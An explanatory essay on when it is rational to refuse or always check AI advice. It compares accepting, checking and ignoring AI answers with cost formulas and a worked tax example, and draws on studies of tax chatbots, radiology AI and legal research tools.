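# When blanket distrust of AI advice is rational, given what it costs to check

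## What blanket distrust of AI advice means

Blanket distrust of AI advice is a policy of never acting on a given class of AI advice just because an AI system gave it, however plausible it looks. The class might be chatbots' answers to questions, programs' readings of medical scans, or lists of court cases for legal briefs. A person who follows the policy can still check the advice or ignore it, but has decided in advance not to accept any of it unchecked. Whether this is wise depends on how often the advice is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how hard mistakes are to find, and what the person would do without the advice.

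### A tax question

An American buys a house, sells it some months later to move for work, and asks a chatbot whether she owes tax on the sale. It answers with a confident paragraph. US law generally exempts the gain on a main home only if the seller has owned and lived in it for two years, but it allows a partial exemption for people who move for a job, so a flat yes or no may mislead her.

The AI's error rate in tax varies sharply with the kind of question. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a 2026 test in which three staff members of the personal-finance site NerdWallet each asked three chatbots the same seven questions. The chatbots all scored nearly perfectly on questions from a practice quiz for professional tax preparers. They made more mistakes on open questions about invented filers, including a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000 and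 several answers that named the wrong state to file in. The New York Times, in an article that ran in Malaysia as The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), gave four chatbots eight fictional tax situations to work through in full. They missed the correct refund or tax bill by more than $2,000 on average, though they did well on simple questions. Developers have released stronger models since, so these error rates reflect the chatbots of early 2026. The house seller's question lies somewhere between the quiz and the full return, since answering it means applying a legal rule to her own dates and reasons.

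Verification cost is the time, money, skill and attention that she needs to find out whether the answer is right. It is sometimes very small. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT for help investing a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is actually £20,000, and ChatGPT missed the error, which anyone could have found by looking up one figure. The house sale takes longer to check, because she has to find the official guidance, read its conditions and compare them with her own case. Checks also differ in their detection rate, the share of wrong answers they catch for a given amount of effort. One of Woock's colleagues suggests searching a tax document for any number that a chatbot has extracted from it. This takes seconds and exposes invented numbers, but it cannot show that a genuine number belongs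 on the line where the chatbot put it.

The stakes are the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The house seller may get an unexpected bill from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or a smaller refund than the law allows. Woock notes that tax software or an accountant will probably catch a chatbot's errors before an ordinary return is filed, but a mistake in long-term tax planning may take years to discover, and by then it is probably too late to undo.

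Her outside option, meaning what she would do without the AI, also takes effort and can give her a wrong answer. She might walk into an IRS office, for example. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) describes 91 unannounced visits that government auditors made in the 2025 tax season, each time asking one of three questions, including the one about the house. They got full assistance on 61 visits, and on 28 of those (46 percent) the answer was wrong. The auditors picked offices that their own staff could reach, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole country, and 20 of the 28 errors concerned a different question, about a refund that had gone to pay a spouse's old taxes. Nobody put the same questions to a chatbot for comparison. Still, a taxpayer who refuses AI advice on principle may end up relying on a source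 that is often wrong.

She would not need a policy if she could spot the wrong answers by reading them. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before acting, without a full check. Woock found that the chatbots' wrong answers had the same confident tone as the rest, which removes one cue that readers use with human advisers.

### Rejection and checking

The stronger form of blanket distrust is blanket rejection, in which a person ignores all AI advice without checking it. The weaker form is blanket checking, in which she checks every piece of advice before using it. She never relies on the AI's word alone under either policy, but the two require very different amounts of effort.

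Suppose someone has fifty tax questions a year and a chatbot gets five of them wrong. Checking an answer against an official page takes her ten minutes, and working one out from scratch takes an hour. Under blanket rejection, she spends fifty hours a year and risks her own mistakes. Under blanket checking, she spends a little over eight hours, plus up to five more redoing the answers that fail, and risks harm from any errors her checks miss. If a check also takes an hour, it saves her no time, and the chatbot is at best a second opinion. Decision theory can be used to weigh the same quantities for a single answer, but a blanket policy needs estimates that are roughly right for a whole class of answers.

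The two forms of distrust have different drawbacks, so an argument for one often fails for the other. If wrong answers look just like right ones, that is a good reason to check advice, but not to reject advice that can be checked in a minute. Rejection makes more sense than checking when checking takes as long as doing the work oneself. When a person suspects that a system's operator wants to steer her, checking the facts may wrongly reassure her, because a selection of accurate facts can still give a slanted picture. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) defends a careful, distrustful stance for roughly this kind of situation, where people have good reason to believe that someone is using an AI system in tension with their interests. Such distrust can be justified even if the system's error rate is low.

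A person can question AI every time and still use it. In United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* (August 2026), subtitled "Why We Must Always Question AI", Tshilidzi Marwala argues that we should "trust it enough to use it, never enough to obey it". He compares AI to a very able junior analyst and wants institutions to build verification into their use of it. Despite the "always" in his subtitle, he forbids unsupervised use only where the consequences are significant. He also defends a farm sensor that is less accurate than a laboratory, provided that the farmer knows its readings are estimates and would otherwise have no measurement at all. This argument counts directly against blanket rejection, because it depends on what the farmer would have without the sensor.

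### What a rule covers and whom it binds

A policy of blanket distrust applies to a class of advice, which may cover one system, one subject, one kind of task or all AI. The New York Times concluded from its test that people should not use a chatbot to file a tax return, which is a rule about a task. The article leaves room for other uses and cites tax experts who find the tools helpful alongside manual research. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, gave a rule about a subject when it told taxpayers not to rely solely on AI for tax advice. It cited an informal Washington Post review in which the chatbots of two leading tax-preparation companies gave inaccurate or irrelevant replies to as many as half of 16 complex questions. Those chatbots are now more than two years old.

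A rule to distrust a wide class of advice is easy to remember, but it covers advice of very different quality. "All tax advice", for example, covers both the quiz questions that chatbots got almost all right in one test and the full returns that they got wrong in another. A rule about a narrower class, such as complex tax questions, fits the evidence better, but it only protects a user who can tell whether her question is complex.

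A taxpayer can drop a rule she made for herself, but a professional may have no such freedom. In June 2026 the IRS office that oversees the conduct of tax practitioners told them that they keep full responsibility for work they produce with AI and must verify its facts, citations and calculations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. CFO Brew's *IRS to tax pros* quotes the instruction to "thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before they go to a client or to the IRS. This requires blanket checking across the profession but doesn't limit how much AI a practitioner uses. Other institutions refuse AI-generated material outright. An institutional rule can also make the practitioner spend time on checking while sparing the client much of the loss from errors.

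### Doubt, suspended judgement and dislike

Blanket distrust is a rule about action, so it differs from several states of mind that often accompany it, such as low confidence that an answer is right. A tax preparer may believe that 98 of 100 AI calculations are correct and still check all 100 because the rules require it. Someone else may think a chatbot's restaurant tip has barely an even chance of being good and follow it anyway, because a dull dinner would do little harm.

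Suspending judgement means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. The house seller may have no opinion on whether the chatbot is right, but she still has to put a figure on her return by the filing deadline. Disliking AI is also different from distrusting its advice, because someone who dislikes it can still depend on it at work all day, while an enthusiast can check every line. Marwala describes himself as a believer in AI's potential for human development.

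Research on automation separated attitude from behaviour well before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour, which trust guides but does not determine. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because she has no time to turn it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

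Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that checking can be a routine unconnected with distrust, like proofreading. Pyae asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trust the answers and whether they double-check before acting. About two thirds said they double-check and just over a third said they trust the answers, and the two replies were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.01, where a strongly negative number would mean that people who trust more check less). One participant reported usually trusting the chatbot and always checking it.

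The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Pyae measured each attitude with a single question and relied on participants' descriptions of their own behaviour, and seven in ten participants were students. When Pyae left out five participants who had given identical answers to every item, the correlation between trust and checking moved to −0.12, with a 95 percent interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so trust may reduce checking a little after all. Participants also checked selectively. When asked what they always verify, 68 percent named facts, 52 percent numbers and 37 percent creative ideas. Still, many of these users plainly check without thinking badly of the tool, and for them an argument that AI deserves more trust would not settle whether to keep checking.

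### Calibrated reliance and its two failures

The usual alternative to a blanket policy is calibrated reliance, which means relying on advice as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Overreliance means using AI advice more than best serves the user's goals, and underreliance means using it less than that.

These ideas come from the study of cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or overreliance on it, from disuse, its neglect or underuse. They observed that misuse leads people to stop monitoring the machine properly, and that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which become more frequent when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned,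 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. The IRS offices are a recent case of disuse. The IRS required staff there to use a reference program that leads them through a series of questions to the correct answer, but TIGTA saw that they did not always use it.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for how closely trust attaches to particular functions instead of the machine as a whole. Blanket distrust has no resolution within the class of advice it covers, because it treats the most and least reliable answers alike. Its merit therefore depends heavily on which advice the class includes.

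Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities. That makes distrust a mistake by definition, so nobody could ask when it is rational. Blanket distrust here means a policy, which may or may not be a mistake. It amounts to underreliance only if another policy would have served the user better, counting the time she spends on checking.

### Distrust as a separate attitude

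Some psychologists hold that distrust is useful in its own right. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) proposes that a healthy amount of it, alongside trust, could help against both overtrust and disuse. Peters and Scharlau (2025) develop the idea in *Interacting with fallible AI*, defining trust as willingness to rely on AI and distrust as hesitance to rely on it. Following earlier work on organisations, they treat the two as related but separate dimensions. On this view, a person can be high on both, using the AI eagerly while double-checking some of its output. A single scale from distrust to trust cannot represent such a person, and it cannot distinguish a user who trusts an AI because she knows its limits from one who trusts it because she has never thought about them.

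Peters and Scharlau then tested whether encouraging distrust improves decisions. They had 131 people sort images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated fakes, first unaided and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had generated the advice themselves. Its accuracy started at about 90 percent, fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent, and then recovered. One group, chosen at random, read that they should use the advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The other read that the AI was very good but could make mistakes, and that they should use it.

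The warning did not help. Peters and Scharlau scored performance with d′, a statistic that is zero for pure guessing and rises as people separate the categories better. Advice raised the score by 0.85 in the warned group and by 0.89 in the other. Warned participants gained slightly less from correct advice, with no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice. Across both groups, people who reported more distrust tended to lose less from bad advice and gain less from good advice. Their distrust was associated with a weaker influence of advice in general, which falls short of the theory's ideal of selective vigilance.

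The experiment is better evidence about warnings than about blanket checking. Participants could check the advice only by looking at the image, and could not look up where it came from. A taxpayer who can consult an official page is better placed to check. The money at risk was also small, and probably few participants were skilled at the task. Peters and Scharlau suggest that expertise may be what makes distrust useful, because experts are more likely to distrust advice when it is wrong.

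## Ignore, check or accept: the decision about a single answer

A blanket policy is easier to judge once we know the best response to a single answer. Someone who receives an answer from an AI system can ignore it and do the work herself, check it before using it, or accept it as it stands. Decision theory compares these options by their expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

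### What each option costs

Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right, and q the probability that the person would get the right answer alone. L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, k is the cost of working alone, c is the verification cost and d is the detection rate. L, k and c have to be in the same unit. Minutes work well, because the person can express the harm from an error as the time they would give up to avoid it.

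If she accepts the answer, she loses L whenever the AI is wrong, so her expected loss is (1 − p)L. If she ignores it, she spends k on doing the work herself and still makes some mistakes, so her expected loss is W = k + (1 − q)L.

Checking costs c whatever happens. If the AI was right, she uses the answer and pays nothing more, assuming that a check never rejects a right answer. If the AI was wrong, the check misses the error with probability 1 − d and she suffers the whole loss L. With probability d it catches the error, and she then does the work alone at cost W. The expected cost of checking is therefore

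c + (1 − p) × ((1 − d)L + dW), where W = k + (1 − q)L.

These formulas show which option would serve her best, but she may not choose it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people do make roughly this comparison, weighing the drawbacks and benefits of doing a task alone, verifying the AI's prediction or accepting it unchecked.

### When ignoring the answer is best

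Working alone is better than accepting the AI's answer only if (q − p)L, the expected loss she avoids by relying on herself, is greater than k, the work it takes. If the AI is at least as accurate as she is, (q − p)L is zero or negative, so ignoring the answer is never better than accepting it. This is true however bad an error would be, because she would make that error at least as often herself.

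In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 percent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60 percent of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work (11.5 divided by 0.245). GPT-4 is an old model, and some of the consultants may have checked its work, but the calculation applies to any tool that is faster and less accurate than its user.

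Ignoring the answer must also be better than checking it. If the check is perfect (d = 1), this is true only when c is greater than pW, because checking saves her W whenever the AI is right, an expected saving of pW. An imperfect check misses some errors, which lowers the threshold for c by (1 − p)(1 − d)(L − W), the chance of a missed error multiplied by the extra harm it does.

So ignoring a single answer makes sense only if the person is more accurate than the AI by enough to justify doing the work themselves, and checking is either laborious or likely to miss errors. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of review. Where checking costs much less than producing, as in extracting fields from documents, a tool pays for itself even if staff review everything. It doesn't pay for itself in judgement-heavy work, where checking costs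 nearly as much as deciding.

Checking is better than accepting when c is less than (1 − p)d(L − W), where (1 − p)d is the probability that the check catches an error and L − W is what she saves by catching it.

### A worked example

Suppose a taxpayer needs 20 minutes to work out the answer to a tax question from official guidance. She would get it right nine times in ten, and a chatbot would get it right eight times in ten. Fixing a wrong answer would take her 300 minutes of letters and amended forms. She can check the chatbot's answer in 5 minutes, and would catch nine in ten wrong answers.

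The expected time is 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes for accepting, 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 minutes for working alone, and 5 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 50) = 20 minutes for checking, which is by far the shortest. The table shows what happens when q, k and d stay the same and the other numbers change.

| Case | Accept | Ignore | Check | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, L = 300, c = 5 | 60 | 50 | 20 | Check |
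| p = 0.8, L = 300, c = 40 | 60 | 50 | 55 | Ignore |
| p = 0.9, L = 300, c = 40 | 30 | 50 | 47.5 | Accept |
| p = 0.8, L = 3,000, c = 40 | 600 | 320 | 158 | Check |

In the second row, checking takes twice as long as doing the work, and ignoring the chatbot becomes the best choice by a small margin. If the chatbot's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, accepting its answer becomes the best choice, because the chatbot is then as accurate as she is and saves her 20 minutes.

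The last row is the most relevant to blanket distrust, because people often give high stakes as the reason for refusing AI advice. When the loss from a wrong answer rises tenfold, the total for ignoring the chatbot rises from 50 to 320 minutes, since she makes mistakes too. About 4 percent of answers are still wrong after a check, compared with 10 percent of those she works out alone. High stakes favour the option that leaves the fewest errors, which here is checking, even when a check takes 40 minutes.

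A poor check reverses this. If it caught only half of the chatbot's errors, 11 percent of answers would still be wrong, slightly more than her own 10 percent. If a wrong answer lost her 3,000 minutes, the average total loss, including time spent, would be 372 minutes with checking and 320 with ignoring the chatbot. In this example, rising stakes favour checking over working alone only if the check catches more than about 56 percent of the chatbot's errors. Higher stakes therefore favour checking over ignoring only where checked advice is more accurate than unaided work.

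### Two thresholds for reliability

If everything else stays fixed, the best option depends on p, the AI's reliability. With the five-minute check and a loss of 300 minutes, the taxpayer should ignore the chatbot if it is right less than 40 percent of the time, check its answers if it is right between 40 and about 98 percent of the time, and accept them without checking if it is right more often than that.

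A doctor who suspects a disease faces a decision with the same structure, since she can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat the patient at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test and follow the result if it is in between. A test makes sense only if its result could change what she does. Likewise, there is no point in checking an AI's answer if you would use it whatever you found.

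The range of reliability in which checking is best shrinks as checks take longer, and it can vanish. It does vanish with the forty-minute check, so the taxpayer should ignore the chatbot if it is right less than 83 percent of the time and accept its answers otherwise. The longest check worth doing at any level of reliability takes dW(1 − W/L), which is 37.5 minutes in this example. The formula comes from the level of reliability at which accepting and ignoring are equally good, because a check is most useful there.

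Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer, a Claude model, would follow a threshold like this when checking short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. In the prompt, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and an undetected error lost 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. At a stated error rate of 2 percent, the model checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5 percent it checked everything in just over half of them, and from 10 percent upwards it always checked everything. The test shows that one model can apply the rule when its instructions state the times involved, but it is not evidence about people.

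Companies already use a version of the checking option to estimate what AI can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, considers an expert who tries a model, reviews the output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task herself if nothing works. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review time. Lijo reports from the paper that, with review and repairs included, GPT-5 made experts between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast. He also calculates that even if every output had been right, review time would have limited the gain to 3.6 times. Newer models are much better than GPT-5, but for someone who reviews everything, only faster review can raise that limit, not greater accuracy.

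### When someone else bears the loss

So far, the person who checks the answer has also been the one who suffers if it is wrong. At work, an employee usually does the checking, while the institution bears most of the loss from an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this situation in *Delegation and Verification under AI*.

A worker in their model decides whether to delegate a task to the AI and how much effort, s, to spend on verifying the result, from 0 to 1. A detection function, φ(s), gives the share of errors she catches. It is zero when she makes no effort, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. A common choice is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good she is at verification. A worker with α = 2 catches about 63 percent of errors at half effort and 86 percent at full effort. The cost of verification rises more and more steeply, because she starts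 with a quick look for obvious mistakes and ends up recalculating everything or asking an expert. At any level of effort, her decision is the one described above, with φ(s) in place of d and the sum of her gain from success and her loss from failure in place of L.

A person's best choice is always one of three: manual work, where she ignores the AI; pure delegation, where she accepts its output unchecked; or verified delegation, where she checks it. If she is bad at catching the AI's errors, she should do the task herself when it takes little effort and delegate without checking when it is laborious. If she is good at catching errors, she should delegate and check.

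Behaviour changes abruptly at the boundaries between these regimes. If the worker delegated only some of the time, her expected cost would be a weighted average of the cost of delegating and the cost of working alone, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two. So she does best by delegating always or never. In the tax example, checking saves one minute compared with ignoring if the check takes 34 minutes, and loses one minute if it takes 36. A two-minute difference in checking time is therefore enough to turn a person who uses the chatbot for everything into one who never uses it. Huang and colleagues show that the change becomes gradual if delegation carries an extra private cost that grows faster than the share of work delegated.

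At a boundary, the worker is almost indifferent between two ways of working, but the institution may not be, so a better AI can lower the quality of the work the institution gets. In an example using the paper's illustrative numbers, a worker cannot detect any of the AI's errors. She is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. She loses 14 units from an error and the institution loses 26, and the institution counts each unit of her effort as only 0.3. Suppose the task takes her 1 unit of effort. Accepting the AI's work would save her that unit, but she would lose an average of 1.4 units from the extra errors, so she works alone.

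Now the AI improves to 70 percent. She would lose only 0.7 units from the extra errors, so she hands all her work to the AI. The institution's success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent, a loss of 1.3 units, and it gains only 0.3 from her reduced effort. It is one unit worse off, although the AI is better and the worker's choice is right by her own standards. The AI would have to reach about 74 percent before the institution was as well off as at the start.

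Better verification can cause a similar problem. A worker who learns to catch a few errors may switch from manual work to checked AI output before her checks are good enough for the institution. In the paper's examples, rewarding verification that the institution can observe narrows the range of workers whose quality falls. An institution that cannot observe verification has a reason to restrict AI even when each employee would rationally choose to use it, because its stakes differ from theirs. This reason would not apply to someone working for herself.

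### One radiologist's figures

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from a radiologist who diagnosed chest X-rays alone and with an AI's predictions. They counted a case as right only if the diagnosis matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the radiologist was right 44.7 percent of the time alone and 39.5 percent with the AI. The AI alone was right 36.8 percent of the time.

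Huang and colleagues put the average time per case at 172.5 without the AI and 116.8 with it. They don't state the unit, but *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025), which describes the data, gives all times in seconds. The recorded time was actually longer with the AI than without it. Huang and colleagues reasoned that radiologists spent some of that time reading the AI's output and entering information, so they subtracted an estimate of that part. The estimate was the radiologist's average time alone multiplied by the share of cases in which the final diagnosis matched the AI's. The 116.8 seconds, and the saving of almost a minute per case that they imply, therefore depend on a modelling assumption and were not measured directly.

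From these numbers they infer that the radiologist caught only 9.3 percent of the AI's errors (φ = 0.093), despite checking at about 90 percent of maximum effort. Under the fitted model, this radiologist should work alone. The simple formulas give the same result if errors are serious enough. With p = 0.368, q = 0.447 and k = 172.5 seconds, working alone is better than accepting the AI's answer when an error is worse than losing about 36 minutes. Checking is never the best option, however serious the errors, because it takes a long time and catches so few of them.

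This is a good illustration of how a weak check can make rejection sensible, but it is very thin evidence about radiologists. The radiologist was right in 17 cases when working alone and 15 with the AI, and the AI was right in 14, so the estimated ability to catch errors depends on a single extra case. The experiment also assigned the radiologist to use the AI in some sessions, so it does not show whether this person would have chosen to. According to Moehring and colleagues, participants in this part of the experiment received no bonus for accuracy, which may have reduced their effort. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the radiologist cared about being right. They inferred it by assuming that the level of checking was optimal, so the exercise cannot test whether people behave as the model predicts. They present it as an illustration of how to fit the model and do not claim to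 have validated it.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, so that when she catches a mistake and redoes the work, she is right with her usual probability q. But questions the AI gets wrong may also be harder for her. Suppose the taxpayer is right 90 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time on questions the chatbot gets wrong. The expected loss with the five-minute check then rises from 20 to about 36 minutes. That check is still the best option, but the longest check worth making falls from 35 minutes to about 19.

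*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports shared errors of this kind in the full experiment from which the radiologist's data came. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the 227 radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average and slowed them by about 4 percent. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

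That conclusion favours ignoring or accepting over combining the two, the opposite of the result in the tax example. The results probably differ because the kind of check differs. The radiologists saw a probability next to an image they were already reading, and had no independent source to compare it with. The taxpayer can look at the official guidance, which does not share the chatbot's errors.

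The formulas also treat p as known, but in practice it is an estimate. How much this matters depends on how long checking takes. If it takes five minutes, checking is the taxpayer's best choice whether the chatbot is right 45 or 95 percent of the time, so a rough guess is good enough. If it takes forty minutes, she should accept the answer when p is above 83 percent and ignore it when p is below, so she needs a much better estimate.

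Underestimating how often the AI is wrong can waste more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, the person always uses the AI and decides only how long to check. In his main example, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while someone who thinks they are ten times more common loses about 7 minutes by checking too much. His AI reviewer checked too little when its prompt understated the error rate. When the prompt gave a rate of 3 percent and the true rate was 30 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs. None remained when the prompt gave the true rate.

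This asymmetry supports excessive checking more than it supports rejection. If the taxpayer wrongly believes the chatbot is right only 30 percent of the time, she ignores it and loses 50 minutes instead of the 20 that checking would take. If she wrongly believes it is right 99 percent of the time, she accepts its answers and loses 60. She therefore loses 30 extra minutes from too little trust and 40 from too much, a far smaller difference than in Lijo's model.

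Real checks also produce false alarms, in which a person rejects a right answer. If f is the share of right answers that she rejects, the expected loss from checking rises by pfW, because she redoes work unnecessarily and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the tax example, rejecting one right answer in ten adds 4 minutes. False alarms hardly matter with a five-minute check, since she would have to reject three quarters of the right answers before ignoring the chatbot became the better choice. With a thirty-minute check, one in eight would be enough. False alarms become more of a problem as AI improves, because there are more right answers to reject.

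In 4.9 percent of cases the radiologist apparently raised a false alarm, overriding an AI diagnosis that matched the experts' labels. Huang and colleagues left those cases out because their model does not allow for false alarms. Without them, the radiologist with the AI could not score lower than the AI alone, so the reported 39.5 percent is probably too favourable to the combination.

Finally, the formulas cover one decision at a time. A person who uses the same system for months learns something about p from every check, so a check that isn't worthwhile for one answer may be worthwhile if it guides her on the next hundred. Time spent on one answer also can't be spent on others. A worker with too little time may be unable to work alone, and Huang and colleagues find that such limits lead people who are poor at verification to accept AI output unchecked.

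One study suggests that decisions about AI advice do change with repeated use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned the tool deserved more trust, or that they questioned it less because they were busier.

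## What checking costs and what it catches

Whether to ignore, check or accept an AI's answer depends heavily on how long a check takes and how many errors it catches. Both vary greatly between kinds of answer, and a blanket rule has to cover every kind.

### The work in a check

Checking an AI's answer can involve finding a source that doesn't depend on the AI, understanding it, redoing the reasoning from the source to the answer, and staying alert throughout. Checking the Isa allowance took little more than finding the source, but the house sale required further work after that.

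Each part of checking can be made easier in a different way. A link to the official page shortens the search but not the reading, though an expert reads faster. Software can repeat a calculation. The effort of staying alert is harder to reduce. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews titled a 2008 paper *Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful*, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites it in a proposal for governing AI output where losses are high.

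Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists what a reader has to do to check a scientific paper: identify the main claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods and keep track of the limitations. The author worked out this structure once, but every reader who checks the paper has to reconstruct it. Prose makes this harder because it turns a network of claims into a single line of text, where a phrase like "it follows that" may be the only sign that one claim depends on another. An AI system can also write the prose without any such network behind it. Ma proposes that authors publish the network itself, with each claim linked to its evidence and assumptions. A prototype exists, but Ma does not measure how much time it would save.

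### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Suppose an AI reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. Finding the factors by trial division would mean trying each prime in order up to 89, the twenty-fourth. Many problems seem to have solutions that are easier to check than to find, although nobody has settled whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, a question known as P versus NP.

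*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calls easy checking "the only free lunch" available for training AI to reason reliably. Its best example is the proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof, regardless of how confident the writing sounds. But people have to put the problem in a form the program can check, which may exclude sound ideas that are hard to formalise. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes the same approach for law, writing legal claims in a formal language so that software can verify the argument. This would make some legal answers much easier to check, but somebody would still have to confirm that the formal version matches the facts of the case.

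Tests can also check code in seconds, but they cover only the behaviour their author thought of. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers work from an AI coding agent. The programmers readily noticed defects that made the automated checks fail, but they often missed defects that the checks didn't catch.

A literature summary is much harder to check. A reader can look up each cited paper, but to find out what the summary left out she has to search the field herself, which is most of the work of writing a summary. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, warns that AI summaries tend to understate real disagreements between scholars. Such a summary may misrepresent the field even if every sentence matches its source.

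For a strategic judgement, such as whether a company should enter a new market, there may be no source to check the AI's recommendation against. A manager can check the facts behind it, but to judge the recommendation she has to weigh those facts herself, which takes about as long as deciding without the AI. Even the outcome, years later, won't show what would have happened if the company had chosen differently.

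*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this difference with one curve for the cost of automating each task and another for the cost of verifying the result. In MIT Sloan's summary, AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge. If so, checking will make up a growing share of the total cost of using AI.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking often cancels what lawyers gain from AI. He reasons that generative models cannot determine whether their statements are true, and that their workings are too opaque for a lawyer to see where the reasoning went wrong. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he cites a study of tools that are now old, in which even those made for law firms gave false or inaccurate information between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

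He then adds that lawyers have strict duties of honesty, must stand by the accuracy of whatever they produce, and risk court sanctions for invented citations. He concludes that they must verify AI output exhaustively, so the net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the verification cost. By his definitions, which Above the Law quotes, the gain includes savings on time, salaries and the firm's resources, and the cost covers manual checks for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

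Yuvaraj's last premise, which makes the argument a paradox, is that verification costs rise along with efficiency. The more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients and the more important checking becomes. The net value of using AI is then often negligible for research, drafting and document review. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and does not say that lawyers should never use AI. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, adds that more complex tasks cost more to check.

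*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a sharp reply in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no new data, such as timings of lawyers at work, and that a tool can be useless for legal research and still save time elsewhere. It adds that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that people make mistakes too. A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice disagreed in the comments, arguing that it can take a long time to establish that a case doesn't exist, and that a lawyer has to worry about what the AI omitted as well as what it included.

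The cost formulas help show what is right in each position. A lawyer with a duty to verify cannot accept the AI's work unchecked, so she must either check it or work alone. If her checks are thorough, AI is worth using when a check takes less time than it saves on average. A faster AI does not by itself make the check longer, since the cases cited in a draft take as long to read whether the tool produced it in ten seconds or ten minutes.

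Yuvaraj's argument about rising costs to clients isn't enough to establish the paradox, because higher stakes strengthen the case for checked AI work if it contains fewer errors than unaided work. The paradox also needs the premise that checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

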